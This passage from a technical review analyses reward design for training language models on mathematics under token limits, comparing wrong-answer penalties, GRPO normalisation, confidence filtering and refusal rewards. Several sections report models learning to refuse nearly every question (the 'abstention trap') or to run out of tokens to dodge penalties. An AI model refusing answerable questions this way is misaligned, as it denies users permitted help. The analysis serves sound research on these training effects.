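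In *Towards Flash Thinking via Decoupled Advantage Policy Optimization*, Tan, Gao and colleagues (2025) use a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one and −1 for a response that exceeds about 16,000 tokens. They chose this reward because roughly 10% of their model's responses were excessively repetitive and abnormally long.

Other rules give 0 to an explicit refusal. He, He and colleagues describe three: TruthRL, which uses a fixed penalty of 1; Reinforced Hesitation, which trains a separate model for each penalty; and Explicit Risk Thresholding, which puts a target t in the prompt and sets the penalty to match it.

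| Rule | Correct | Wrong | No answer | Break-even accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary reward | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| DAPO, basic reward | 1 | −1 | −1 | 0% |
| DAPO with its length penalty | 1 | −1 | −2 | −50% |
| Nguyen and colleagues | 1 | −0.5 | −1 | −33% |
| Tan and colleagues | 1 | 0 | −1 | −100% |
| GRPO-LEAD, as in its figure | about 1 | −1 | 0 | about 50% |
| TruthRL | 1 | −1 | 0 (refusal) | 50% |
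| Reinforced Hesitation | 1 | −λ | 0 (refusal) | λ / (1 + λ) |
| Explicit Risk Thresholding | 1 | −t / (1 − t) | 0 (refusal) | t |

The table leaves out bonuses and deductions for the length of an answer. When the break-even accuracy is negative, even an answer certain to be wrong earns more than no answer, which also makes continuing riskier. In the stopping example, the chance of finishing needed to make continuing worthwhile rises from 12.5% under the binary reward to 38% under the rule of Nguyen and colleagues, 46% under DAPO's rule with the length penalty, and 61% under the rule of Tan and colleagues.

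Tan and colleagues noticed that a wrong answer could get a positive advantage when other responses in its group were too long, so they capped the advantage of wrong answers at 0. In the group of eight, this lowers the advantage of each wrong guess from +0.54 to 0, while each cut-off response stays at −0.90. Training no longer directly makes wrong guesses more likely, but they still get a higher advantage than unfinished reasoning.

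A penalty for repetition would avoid much of this problem, because a long argument that doesn't repeat itself wouldn't incur it. Zhang and Zuo used one in the last stage of training their larger model, which had begun to repeat phrases. They gave repetition a reward of −1.5 and temporarily removed the length reward, and they report that both accuracy and precision improved.

### How GRPO can change the threshold

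Even when a cut-off response scores above a wrong answer, GRPO's division by the standard deviation can change the break-even accuracy. In a group with only two different rewards, the division cancels the size of the gap. In a group of four wrong answers and four cut-off responses, for example, the wrong answers get an advantage of −1 and the cut-off responses get +1, whether the penalty is 0.001 or 9. The size of the penalty matters only in groups that contain correct, wrong and missing answers, and He, He and colleagues found that such groups were rare in their training runs.

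A tiny penalty can therefore have a large effect. Suppose every group has four guesses and four cut-off responses, and each guess has the same chance of being right. Averaged over all possible results, a penalty of 0.001 discourages guesses that are right less than about 25% of the time, although its break-even accuracy is only 0.1%. Most of this effect comes from groups in which all four guesses are wrong. These groups provide no signal under the binary reward, but with any penalty they push strongly against guessing.

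When answers are rare, a penalty of any size acts like a penalty of 1. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) show this in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* for models that can refuse to answer, and the same arithmetic applies to cut-off responses that earn 0. If only one response in a group of eight gives an answer, its advantage is +2.65 when right and −2.65 when wrong, whatever the value of λ. Training then favours answering whenever the chance of being right is above 50%. In their example, a penalty of 4.5 should favour answering only when that chance is above 82%, but the threshold is still 50%. A penalty of 0.25 would discourage answers with a 20% to 50% chance of being right, which the developer meant to allow.

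A penalty of 1 avoids both distortions. Because its rewards of 1, 0 and −1 are evenly spaced, swapping the right and wrong answers in a group reverses every advantage, so the threshold stays at 50% however many responses give an answer. GRPO-LEAD uses this value. For any other threshold, the simplest fix is to omit the division, as Dr. GRPO does. The average push towards answering is then proportional to (1 + λ)q − λ, which changes sign at the intended accuracy.

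Without the division, a few mistakes can dominate an update when the penalty is large. At a target of 90%, for example, a wrong answer receives −9 while a correct one receives 1. To counter this, He, He and colleagues multiply all the rewards by a factor that shrinks as the target rises. With a factor of 0.1, the rewards of 1, −9 and 0 become 0.1, −0.9 and 0, and the break-even accuracy is still 90%.

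A model trained to follow whatever target the prompt stated learned to decline more often at higher targets when the division was left out. With the division restored, it behaved almost the same at every target, as the paper's analysis predicts. But the model also failed to distinguish the targets without the division when the full shrinking factor was applied from the start. The factor had to be introduced gradually, so the division is not the only thing that can keep a model from learning to respond to the size of a penalty.

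### Learning from wrong answers alone

Making wrong answers less likely can improve a model even without any reward for correct ones. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) split ordinary training into a part that makes correct responses more likely and a part that makes incorrect responses less likely, then trained models with each part separately.

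Training on incorrect responses alone improved Pass@K over the untrained model at every K up to 256 and often matched or beat full training with GRPO. Training on correct responses alone improved Pass@1 but made the responses less varied, so the model did worse when it had many attempts. Zhu and colleagues explain that making a wrong response less likely shifts probability to other responses that were already plausible under the model. Rewarding a correct response concentrates probability on it.

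This result is a good reason not to assume that negative rewards must damage a model's reasoning. It is weaker evidence about guessing under a token limit, because Zhu and colleagues divide responses only into correct and incorrect. Unfinished responses therefore count as incorrect, and the experiment doesn't test what happens when they score higher than wrong answers.

Their explanation also suggests a risk in that case. Suppose 50% of a model's responses to a hard question are cut off, 46% are wrong guesses and 4% are correct guesses. If training removed all the wrong guesses and spread their probability proportionally over the other responses, about 93% of responses would be cut off and 7% would be correct. Accuracy would nearly double and precision would be perfect, but the model would answer only about one time in 14. Real training can't remove wrong guesses this cleanly, because a model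 often can't distinguish them from correct ones.

### A penalty can weaken a reward for short answers

A penalty for wrong answers reduces the effect of a bonus for short correct answers. In the earlier example of GRPO-LEAD's length reward, a short correct response earns 1.05 and a long one earns 0.95. Suppose the other six responses in the group are wrong.

| Reward for the six wrong answers | Short correct response | Long correct response | Difference |
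|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +1.84 | +1.61 | 0.23 |
| −1 | +1.79 | +1.67 | 0.12 |

The two correct responses still differ by 0.10 in reward. But the penalty doubles the gap between the rewards for correct and wrong answers, which roughly doubles the standard deviation. GRPO divides the 0.10 by that standard deviation, so the advantage of being short falls by about half. It would have fallen a little less if some of the six wrong responses had instead been cut off and earned 0.

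Responses became longer when Zhang and Zuo added the penalty. The average rose from 5,323 tokens to 6,104 on the 2024 AIME and from 5,437 to 6,308 on the 2025 AIME, an increase of about 15% on each. Zhang and Zuo think the penalty made the model more careful. A weaker length bonus could also have made responses longer, and an increase in cut-off responses, which are the longest, could have raised the average.

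In the reported figures for the 2025 problems, the share of responses without an answer rose from about 32% to 46%. If each of those responses filled the limit of about 8,000 tokens, the additional cut-off responses account for roughly 60% of the increase in average length. The rest came from finished responses, whose average length rose from roughly 4,300 tokens to 4,900. More careful reasoning and a weaker length bonus could each explain that part. Doubling α, the strength of the length reward, when adding the penalty could separate the two explanations. It would restore the bonus to about its former weight, so any remaining increase in the length of finished responses would have to come from something else.

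## Wrong-answer penalties tested under a hard token limit

Zhang and Zuo added their penalty to a method that already had a length reward and extra weight for hard questions, so their runs couldn't isolate its effect. In a simpler experiment, Chen and Li trained a model under a hard token limit with the binary reward, then trained it again from the same starting point with a penalty for wrong answers.

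### The experiment

Chen and Li tested Qwen3.5-4B and Qwen3-8B with limits of about 4,000 and 8,000 tokens. The main training runs used the lower limit and lasted only 50 updates, which went through 400 mathematics problems twice. They used Dr. GRPO, which doesn't divide by the standard deviation of the rewards, so each penalty kept its intended break-even accuracy.

Training and the main tests both used budget forcing. If the model was still reasoning after using half of its tokens, the software closed the reasoning section and left the other half for an explanation and a final answer. Zavidnyi and colleagues had allowed only 120 extra tokens for the answer, but here the model had about 2,000, so it could keep reasoning in the second half and still run out of tokens, which earned a reward of 0.

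A correct answer earned 1. A wrong answer earned 0 in the binary runs, −1 in one penalty run and −0.25 in another. The break-even accuracies were therefore 0%, 50% and 20%, respectively. The binary results are averages of two training runs with different random seeds, while each penalty result comes from a single run. The main comparison covers only the 8-billion-parameter model.

One test had 500 problems, all with integer answers, from the collection released with DAPO. The training problems came from the same collection. The other test had 300 problems from Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad-level problems whose answers mostly take other forms, such as expressions with square roots.

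### Fewer wrong answers and fewer right ones

The table shows results for Qwen3-8B with a 4,000-token limit. It lists wrong and cut-off responses separately because accuracy among finished responses describes only part of how a model performs under a limit, as *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished* (2026) points out.

| Problems and reward | Correct | Wrong | Cut off | Precision | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
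| DAPO, binary | 41.4% | 18.9% | 36.1% | 69% | 22.5 |
| DAPO, penalty of 0.25 | 33.8% | 15.6% | 46.2% | 68% | 18.2 |
| DAPO, penalty of 1 | 29.4% | 10.2% | 58.2% | 74% | 19.2 |
| Omni-MATH, binary | 29.3% | 30.3% | 36.2% | 49% | −1.0 |
| Omni-MATH, penalty of 0.25 | 23.0% | 29.0% | 43.3% | 44% | −6.0 |
| Omni-MATH, penalty of 1 | 25.0% | 19.7% | 52.7% | 56% | 5.3 |

The remaining few percent of responses finished without a usable answer, for example because they gave two conflicting ones.

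On the DAPO problems, the penalty of 1 nearly halved the wrong answers but also removed more than a quarter of the correct ones. Precision rose while the net score fell. On Omni-MATH, the same penalty removed about a third of the wrong answers and a seventh of the correct ones, and the net score rose.

The net score fell on DAPO and rose on Omni-MATH because a larger share of the lost answers were right on DAPO. The score subtracts wrong answers from right ones, so losing answers raises it only if fewer than half of them are right. The model trained with the penalty of 1 gave 20.7 fewer answers per 100 DAPO problems than the binary model, and 12.0 fewer correct ones, so about 58% of the lost answers were right. On Omni-MATH it gave 14.9 fewer answers and 4.3 fewer correct ones, so only 29% were right.

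The differences in net score are small for tests of this size. Sampling error alone gives each score a margin of about 5 points on 500 problems and 7 or 8 on 300. The 12-point drop in correct DAPO answers is much harder to attribute to chance. The two binary runs differed by only about 2 points on that measure, and the one that shared a random seed with the penalty run scored 11 points higher than it did.

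The break-even formula doesn't explain the smaller penalty's results. A penalty of 0.25 should discourage only answers with less than a 20% chance of being right, yet about 70% of the answers lost on DAPO and 83% of those lost on Omni-MATH were right. GRPO's division by the standard deviation can't be the cause, because Dr. GRPO omits it. The penalty may have slowed learning in general, or this may have been an unlucky run.

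In another run with the penalty of 1, the model could also explicitly decline to answer, which earned a reward of 0, the same as running out of tokens. It declined 0.6% of the DAPO problems and 10% of the Omni-MATH problems. On Omni-MATH it got 20.0% right and 21.0% wrong, which was fewer right and more wrong than the model without that option.

### What binary training added

With budget forcing, the model trained with a penalty of 1 performed almost the same as the untrained model, so the penalty seems to have kept training from changing the model much.

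| Qwen3-8B, 4,000 tokens | Untrained | Binary | Penalty of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAPO, correct | 28.6% | 41.4% | 29.4% |
| DAPO, wrong | 10.6% | 18.9% | 10.2% |
| Omni-MATH, correct | 22.7% | 29.3% | 25.0% |
| Omni-MATH, wrong | 18.7% | 30.3% | 19.7% |

The training records fit this. In the binary run with the same seed, the share of responses that ran out of tokens fell from 64% in the first ten updates to 47% in the last ten. With the penalty, it fell only from 65% to 63%. So the model trained with the penalty failed to learn to finish more often, rather than increasingly avoiding answering.

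Binary training increased both correct and wrong answers. On DAPO, the trained model gave 12.8 more correct answers and 8.3 more wrong ones per 100 problems than the untrained model, so 61% of the additional answers were correct. On Omni-MATH, the share was 36%. Both shares are far above the 3% in Zhang and Zuo's test, although that figure covers only the hardest AIME problems and comes from a model trained with a length reward. For the smaller Qwen model, the shares were 91% on DAPO and 65% on Omni-MATH.

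With an 8,000-token limit, the larger model's result was much worse. On DAPO, binary training added 4.3 points of correct answers and 11.8 points of wrong ones, so only 27% of the additional answers were right. The net score fell from 38.6 to 31.1. This model had trained with half that token limit and may have continued to finish early. The only training at 8,000 tokens was a pilot run of 12 updates that alternated between the two limits, so Chen and Li can't separate the effect of the shorter training limit from that of the binary reward itself.

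The larger model's gains also depended on budget forcing. Without it, the trained model solved 8.2% of DAPO problems at the lower limit and 35.0% at the higher one, compared with 7.6% and 35.4% before training. Zavidnyi and colleagues had found the same without forcing, but they didn't test their trained model with it.

Results on code are better evidence that the model learned more than guessing. The larger model had trained only on mathematics, but with a 4,000-token limit, its share of correct programs on 300 LiveCodeBench problems rose from 42.0% to 49.2%, while wrong programs fell from 9.3% to 8.3%. A program counts as correct only if it passes every test, so a lucky guess is unlikely. The model probably learned to finish its work within the limit.

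### Learning from groups with no correct answer

Chen and Li attribute the weak learning under a penalty to groups in which every response fails. These groups have no effect under the binary reward. With a penalty, groups that contain both wrong answers and responses that ran out of tokens push the model towards running out of tokens, but they contain no example of how to solve the problem.

These groups can dominate training on hard questions. Suppose a response is right 4% of the time, wrong 36% of the time and cut off 60% of the time. The chance that a group of eight contains both kinds of failure and no correct answer is

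0.96⁸ − 0.36⁸ − 0.60⁸ ≈ 70%

Under the binary reward, the model learns only from the 28% of groups that contain at least one correct answer. With a penalty, it learns from 98% of groups, but the additional 70% contain no correct answer to reinforce. In the actual run, the penalty produced more groups with unequal rewards, but the share of cut-off responses barely fell.

Averaged over all groups for this question, a cut-off response gets an advantage of

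7/8 × (λ × 0.36 − 0.04)

which is −0.035 under the binary reward and +0.28 with a penalty of 1. It is positive whenever the model's precision on that question is below the break-even accuracy. A model can be well above 50% precision on average and still be below it on many hard questions.

A penalty that makes wrong answers less likely can make correct ones less likely too. Chen and Li show this with a simplified model that has one score each for correct, wrong and cut-off responses. It converts the scores into probabilities with a softmax, the function that language models use to choose tokens. At the start, 1% of responses are correct, 30% are wrong and 69% are cut off. The reward for correct answers pushes the probability of a correct answer up, but the penalty for wrong answers pushes it down about five times as hard.

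This happens because the update raises the score for running out of tokens and lowers the score for a wrong answer. The probabilities of a correct answer, a wrong answer and a cut-off response must add up to 100%, so raising the score of a common outcome takes probability from the other two, including correct answers. Lowering the score of a less common outcome gives back less. In a group with no correct answer, the update therefore reduces the chance of a correct answer when cut-off responses are more common than wrong ones, and increases it when wrong answers are more common.

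The result depends on the update rule as well as the rewards. Under another standard rule, the chance of a correct answer always rises, and a penalty makes it rise faster. Real training adjusts millions of shared parameters and follows neither rule exactly, so the mathematics shows only that a penalty can reduce correct answers.

### A race between solving and giving up

A second simplified model describes how attempts could disappear altogether. Let r be the chance that the model attempts an answer and q the chance that an attempt is right. Training changes them at the rates

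- change in r = r(1 − r) × [(1 + λ)q − λ]
- change in q = κ(1 + λ) × r × q(1 − q)

The model attempts more problems when q is above the break-even accuracy and fewer when q is below it. Accuracy always improves, but more slowly as attempts become rarer, because the model learns to solve problems only by attempting them. The constant κ sets how quickly the model learns to solve problems relative to how quickly its willingness to answer changes.

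With a penalty of 1 for wrong answers, a model needs 50% accuracy to break even. If it starts at 20%, its attempt rate falls while its accuracy rises. If accuracy reaches 50% before the model stops attempting answers, the attempt rate recovers, and both eventually approach 100%. Otherwise, the attempt rate falls towards zero and accuracy stops improving.

Chen and Li solve these equations exactly. When λ is 1 and κ is 0.5, the quantity (1 − r) / (q(1 − q)) stays constant throughout training, which makes the outcome easy to work out:

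- If the model starts by attempting 25% of problems, the quantity is 0.75 / 0.16, or about 4.7. For accuracy to reach 50%, 1 − r would have to be 4.7 × 0.25, or 1.17, which is impossible. Attempts disappear, and accuracy stalls at about 31%.
- If it starts by attempting 50%, the quantity is about 3.1. When accuracy reaches 50%, 1 − r is 0.78, so the model still attempts 22% of problems. From there it recovers.
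- At 36%, the quantity is exactly 4, and attempts would reach zero just as accuracy reached 50%. The model recovers only if it starts above this rate.

For these settings, the minimum starting attempt rate is (1 − 2q)².

| Initial accuracy of attempts | Attempt rate needed for recovery |
|---|---|
| 10% | above 64% |
| 20% | above 36% |
| 30% | above 16% |
| 40% | above 4% |
| 50% or more | any |

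The boundary also depends on κ. For a model that starts at 20% accuracy, the boundary falls to 20% if κ doubles and rises to 59% if κ halves. With a penalty of 0.25, the break-even accuracy is 20%, so the same model would recover at any attempt rate. Under the binary reward, attempts always increase.

The researchers didn't fit these equations to their training runs, and the equations don't match the runs well on average. Before training, Qwen3-8B answered 39% of the DAPO test problems under budget forcing and got 73% of those answers right. That is well above the break-even accuracy for a penalty of 1, so attempts should have increased according to the equations, but they hardly did. Attempts may have declined on the hard problems and increased on the easy ones, but the published results don't separate the two. Attempts also didn't disappear during the 50 updates. A longer run could test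 whether the model eventually recovers, as the equations allow.

### Withholding uncertain answers after training

Chen and Li propose training with the binary reward and then withholding answers that look unreliable, instead of penalizing wrong answers during training. Their method, Tail-CRC, doesn't change the trained model. It gives each answer an uncertainty score, uses problems with known answers to set a cutoff, and submits only answers that score below it.

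The score uses the probability that the model gave to each token it wrote. A token's surprise is the negative logarithm of that probability, so a token with a 90% probability has a surprise of 0.11 and one with a 10% probability has a surprise of 2.30. To compute the score, Tail-CRC averages the surprise of the most surprising 10% of tokens in the part of the response after the reasoning ends.

Scoring only the final boxed answer works less well, because a model can be almost certain of a short number that follows from a mistaken argument. In one example, the box score accepted a wrong integer and rejected a correct answer containing √3, while the tail score got both right. On Omni-MATH with 4,000 tokens, a randomly chosen wrong answer had a higher tail score than a randomly chosen right one 76% of the time, compared with 63% for the box score. A plain average over the whole explanation and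 answer did about as well as the tail score, so focusing on the most surprising tokens usually isn't necessary.

To set the cutoff, the developer runs the model once on each of, say, 300 held-out problems and chooses a target for wrong answers, such as 6.5% of all problems. The method multiplies 301 by 0.065 and rounds down to 19. It sorts the wrong answers by uncertainty score and uses the 19th lowest score as the cutoff, so at most 18 wrong answers on the held-out problems fall below it. If there are fewer than 19 wrong answers, the method accepts every valid answer.

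The calculation uses 301 because it counts the next problem along with the first 300. If all 301 problems come from the same source, the new one is equally likely to be any of them. At most 19 of the 301 could be wrong and still fall below the cutoff set by the other 300, so the chance of submitting a wrong answer to the new problem is at most 19/301, or 6.3%. This guarantee, called conformal risk control, holds no matter how good the model is.

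The next table shows the filter's effect on Qwen3-8B after binary training. The last column gives the net score of the untrained model without budget forcing. When that model didn't finish, it had usually run out of tokens.

| Test and limit | Correct / wrong, unfiltered | Correct / wrong, filtered | Net score, unfiltered | Net score, filtered | Net score, untrained and unforced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
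| DAPO, 4,000 | 41.4% / 18.9% | 33.9% / 7.1% | 22.5 | 26.8 | 7.2 |
| Omni-MATH, 4,000 | 29.3% / 30.3% | 16.7% / 5.8% | −1.0 | 10.8 | 8.3 |
| DAPO, 8,000 | 57.5% / 26.4% | 39.1% / 5.9% | 31.1 | 33.2 | 34.6 |
| Omni-MATH, 8,000 | 38.8% / 41.8% | 18.0% / 6.5% | −3.0 | 11.5 | 12.7 |

On DAPO with 4,000 tokens, the filtered model had more correct answers and fewer wrong ones than the model trained with a penalty of 1, and its precision was 83%, compared with 74%. With 8,000 tokens, however, the untrained model without forcing had a slightly better net score and fewer wrong answers on both sets. When the limit is looser, a developer who mainly wants to avoid wrong answers may do just as well by letting the untrained model run out of tokens.

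A fair comparison also applies the filter to the model trained with the penalty. With a target of 6.5% and 4,000 tokens, the binary model then had the higher net score, 26.8 to 19.6 on DAPO and 10.8 to 8.3 on Omni-MATH. With a target of 10%, the Omni-MATH gap was only 0.3 points. With 8,000 tokens and a target of 6.5%, the filtered penalty model's share of correct answers on Omni-MATH was 4 points higher than the filtered binary model's. The evidence for binary training followed by filtering is therefore good on DAPO and weak on the harder Omni-MATH problems. On Omni-MATH with 4,000 tokens, even the filtered untrained model with forcing came within 0.2 points of the filtered binary model's net score.

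The guarantee limits wrong answers as a share of all problems, not as a share of the answers users see. A model that answers 13% of problems and gets half of those answers wrong would still meet a 6.5% target. Limiting the error rate among submitted answers takes much more evidence. In the version Chen and Li tested, certifying an error rate of at most 10% required at least 44 accepted answers with no mistakes. On Omni-MATH, they could certify only 3 of 72 combinations of model, token limit and target, all with a 30% target.

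The guarantee also holds only on average over possible sets of held-out problems, so a particular test can exceed the target, as the 7.1% on DAPO did. Across nine models, two limits and two targets, 28 of 36 Omni-MATH results met their target. Over 2,000 different splits of the DAPO problems into held-out and test sets, the larger binary model averaged 6.4% wrong answers at the lower limit. The researchers chose the tail score for DAPO after an earlier plan based on the box score missed its goals, but the Omni-MATH test was independent.

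A confidence cutoff may stop working when the problems change, even if they become easier. Suppose a model's confidence always equals its true chance of being right, and those chances are spread evenly from 0% to 100% across the problems. A cutoff of 80% then accepts answers to 20% of the problems. A tenth of those answers are wrong, which is 2% of all problems. If the chances on an easier set are spread evenly from 50% to 100%, the same cutoff accepts answers to 40% of the problems. A tenth are still wrong, so wrong answers double to 4% of all problems.

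The smaller Qwen model showed a similar failure in practice. The cutoff from DAPO accepted all its valid answers on Omni-MATH, and at the lower token limit the model answered 9.8% of the problems incorrectly, against a target of 6.5%. The developer can set a new cutoff without retraining, and generating responses to 300 problems cost about a dollar, but the developer needs a reliable reference answer for each problem. The model also uses the same number of tokens whether or not the filter withholds its answer.

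### Why two penalties gave different results

Zhang and Zuo's penalty slightly raised pass@1 on the hardest problems, while the one Chen and Li tested lowered it. Both penalties were of size 1, and both made the model answer less often and with higher precision. The next table compares training with each penalty to the same training without it. Its figures are shares of all responses.

| Test | Precision without penalty | Change in answers given | Change in correct answers | Change in net score |
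|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO-LEAD, hardest 2025 AIME problems | 9% | −19.4 points | +0.6 | +20.6 |
| Omni-MATH, 4,000 tokens | 49% | −14.9 points | −4.3 | +6.3 |
| DAPO, 4,000 tokens | 69% | −20.7 points | −12.0 | −3.3 |

The penalty reduced correct answers more where a larger share of the model's answers had been right without it. On the hardest AIME problems, more than nine in ten answers were wrong, so the model could answer far less often and lose almost no correct answers. On DAPO, most answers were right. This difference may explain much of the disagreement between the results, but the first row covers only selected hard problems, while the other two cover whole test sets. Dividing the DAPO results by difficulty would show whether the penalty also removed few correct answers on problems where most answers were wrong.

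It still wouldn't explain an increase in correct answers. For pass@1 to rise, some responses that would have ended in a wrong guess must instead continue to the right answer. GRPO-LEAD let the model use all 8,000 tokens for reasoning. In the newer experiment, the software cut off the reasoning halfway through, so extra caution had less chance to lead to a correct answer. On one DAPO problem, the model trained with the penalty had found that the solutions were the integers from 250 to 299, but it kept checking them and ran out of tokens while counting. The model trained with the binary reward correctly answered 50. This is a selected example, and no one has compared the same penalty with and without budget forcing.

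Another untested explanation is that GRPO-LEAD's penalty helped mainly by undoing guessing that its other changes had encouraged. The binary model on DAPO may have had less guessing to correct. Division by the standard deviation, which GRPO-LEAD used and Dr. GRPO doesn't, is a less likely explanation. With a penalty of 1, it gives relatively more weight to groups with no correct answer, so it should have made GRPO-LEAD's penalty more harmful.

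The number of cut-off responses in training could also matter. At the start of the newer penalty run, about 65% of responses ran out of tokens, so cut-off responses outnumbered wrong answers. In the simplified three-outcome model, groups with no correct answer make correct answers less likely when this happens. If GRPO-LEAD's training problems produced more wrong answers than cut-off responses, such groups would have made correct answers more likely. Zhang and Zuo don't report the share of either.

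Chance could also explain these results, especially GRPO-LEAD's small gain. The 12-point loss on DAPO is much larger, but it comes from one training run of one model. Chen and Li also trained a Llama model from DeepSeek-AI for 25 updates and tested it on 16 DAPO problems. With budget forcing and an 8,000-token limit, the model trained with the penalty solved 4 problems, while the two trained with binary rewards solved 11 and 8. With a 4,000-token limit, the penalty model solved 3, and the binary models solved 1 and 4. Without forcing, the penalty model and the binary model with the same seed each solved 7 at 8,000 tokens. These tests are too small to show whether the loss occurs in other models or depends on budget forcing.

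## Rewarding the model for declining to answer

In nearly all the penalty experiments so far, a model could avoid a wrong answer only by running out of tokens. A model could instead be trained to write "I don't know", which takes a few tokens rather than several thousand and shows the user at once that no answer is coming. A cut-off response stops partway but, unlike a refusal, suggests that a higher limit might help.

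Rules that score a refusal 0, the same as a cut-off response, give the model no reason to refuse rather than continue until it is cut off. In the earlier stopping example with a penalty of 1, continuing earns +0.06 on average and refusing earns 0. When the model has no chance left of finishing, both earn 0. This may be why the model that Chen and Li allowed to decline did so on only 0.6% of the DAPO problems. Scoring cut-off responses slightly lower, at −0.1 for example, would make refusing the better choice when the model can no longer finish. A guess would still need a 50% chance of being right to match a refusal. But if the model never refused, training could compare guesses only with cut-off responses, and the break-even accuracy would drop to 45%.

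None of the six studies below was designed to test a tight token limit. Five train mainly on short factual questions, which models usually get wrong because they don't know a fact, not because they run out of tokens. The sixth uses grade-school math problems with a limit of 768 tokens, which is more than such problems usually need. The studies' results on advantages also apply to cut-off responses, because GRPO's advantages depend only on the rewards. Their results on how quickly a model stops answering apply less well, because a model can decline any question in its first few words but can run out of tokens only by writing a long response.

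### Three reward levels instead of two

Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *TruthRL*, trained models with GRPO on CRAG, a set of factual questions. Their three-level reward gives +1 for a correct answer, 0 for a refusal and −1 for a wrong answer. They compared it with a two-level reward that gives −1 for both refusals and wrong answers, which produces the same advantages as the binary reward. They tested the models on CRAG and three other factual question sets, NaturalQuestions, HotpotQA and MuSiQue. The table gives averages over all four for Llama-3.1-8B, with and without retrieved documents.

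| Documents and reward | Correct | Wrong | Refused | Precision | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With, untrained | 37.7% | 54.1% | 8.2% | 41% | −16.4 |
| With, two levels | 52.2% | 47.7% | 0.1% | 52% | 4.5 |
| With, three levels | 44.4% | 18.8% | 36.8% | 70% | 25.6 |
| Without, untrained | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% | 38% | −20.9 |
| Without, two levels | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0.0% | 37% | −26.7 |
| Without, three levels | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% | 60% | 10.5 |

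The two-level reward almost eliminated refusals. The three-level reward removed most of the wrong answers and fairly few of the correct ones. With documents, the model trained on three levels gave 36.7 fewer answers per 100 questions than the one trained on two, and 7.8 fewer correct answers, so correct answers made up about 21% of the drop. Without documents, they made up 12%. In Chen and Li's experiment on the DAPO problems, 58% of the answers lost to a penalty of the same size were correct. One likely reason for the difference is that a model that doesn't know a fact loses few correct answers by refusing, while a model that is still working on a mathematics problem may be close to solving it.

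Wei and colleagues also varied the reward for refusing on CRAG, with documents.

| Reward for refusing | Break-even accuracy | Correct | Wrong | Refused | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% | 30.8 |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% | 37.2 |
| +0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% | 34.7 |

Raising the reward for declining from −0.5 to 0 removed answers that were right about 13% of the time. Raising it to +0.5 removed answers that were right about 63% of the time, within the 50% to 75% range that the rule should remove. The net score is highest when declining earns 0, as expected, because the total reward then equals the net score.

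The result depended heavily on the checker. In the main runs, another language model judged the answers. When a simple rule-based check replaced it, the trained model refused about 96% of the questions and got almost none right. The rule-based check was probably so strict that it rejected correct answers with unexpected wording. If a model is right 60% of the time but the check accepts only two thirds of its correct answers, its measured accuracy is 40%, which is below the break-even accuracy, so refusing earns more reward than answering.

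### How refusals can take over

The same three-level reward can fail even with a good checker. In *KARL*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) used it to train models on NaturalQuestions, again with a language model as the judge. Refusals rose quickly in the first updates while accuracy fell. Accuracy fell most with the smallest batch size, 64, where the model soon refused every question. Every reward was then 0, so no response had an advantage and learning stopped. In the main comparison, Qwen2.5-7B refused 83% of the questions after training, and its share of correct answers fell from 23.0% to 11.9%.

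Gao and colleagues call this the abstention trap and trace it to groups that contain only wrong answers and refusals. Refusals have a positive advantage in every such group, and these groups were the most common of those that affect refusing. Chen and Li attribute the weak learning in their penalty run to similar groups, which contain only wrong answers and cut-off responses.

Training a model to refuse on one task can also make it refuse on others. After training on factual questions with the three-level reward, Llama-3.1-8B refused 28% of the problems in BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks, and its accuracy there fell from 64.3% to 53.4%. It refused only 3% of grade-school mathematics problems.

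Che and colleagues derive three conditions that must all hold for refusals to take over in the class of models they analyse:

- Answering every question loses reward on average, because the model's average accuracy is below the break-even accuracy.
- The decision to answer depends on parameters that all questions share, so a push towards refusing hard questions also affects easy ones.
- Refusing is an action that the model can choose during training.

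In one simulation, the model is right 90% of the time on half of the questions and 20% on the other half, for an average of 55%. A penalty of 4.5 for a wrong answer sets the break-even accuracy at 82%. The model should therefore answer the easy questions, for an average reward of 5.5 × 0.9 − 4.5 = +0.45, and refuse the hard ones. But answering everything earns about −1.5 on average, so the early updates push the model to refuse everything. Even when it could distinguish the two kinds of question well, it ended up answering none, while the best policy would have answered 47%. With a penalty of 1, the break-even accuracy is 50%, which is below the model's 55% average, and the model doesn't collapse into refusing everything.

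A developer might miss this failure, because the average reward rises from a negative value towards 0 as the model stops answering. The usual penalty for moving away from the original model doesn't prevent the failure. If r is the chance that the model answers, the effects of the reward and the penalty on training are both proportional to r(1 − r). That factor falls from 0.25 when r is 50% to about 0.001 when r is 0.1%, so both effects become about 250 times weaker, and the model can remain stuck declining almost every question for a long time.

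Che and colleagues then tested this on Qwen2.5-1.5B with a mixture of easy and hard factual questions, chosen so that answering all of them would lose reward. The model's first token determined whether it answered or refused. On 500 new questions that it could answer well, its median probability of answering fell from nearly 100% to under 1% within ten updates. When forced to answer, it was still right 94% to 97% of the time, so it had not lost the knowledge. The median stayed at 100% in a control run without the reward signal from the hard questions. This is strong evidence that learning to refuse hard questions suppressed answers to easy ones. In a single run with a 7-billion-parameter model, the probability of answering fell just as fast, but the model began answering again after more than 6,000 updates.

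These runs didn't test letting a model refuse at any point in its response, which would be closer to refusing after long reasoning. Che and colleagues suggest that Wei and colleagues avoided a collapse because they used a penalty of 1 and probably had training questions on which answering earned more reward on average than refusing. Retrieved documents would make that more likely. But low accuracy doesn't always lead to a collapse. Without documents, only 39% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers to CRAG questions were right before training, and the model trained with three reward levels still answered about a third of the questions.

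### Refusal rewards that follow the model's accuracy

A fixed reward treats a refusal the same way whether the other responses to the question are mostly right or mostly wrong. Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *TIAR*, adjust it with the group that GRPO already samples. They start from the three-level reward, calculate the advantages as usual, and then add

1 − 2p̂

to the advantage of each refusal, where p̂ is the share of the group's answers that are right. Suppose a group has one correct answer, three wrong ones and four refusals. The refusals start with an advantage of +0.38. Since p̂ is 25%, the adjustment adds 0.5 and raises it to +0.88. If three of the four answers were right, the refusals would go from −0.38 to −0.88.

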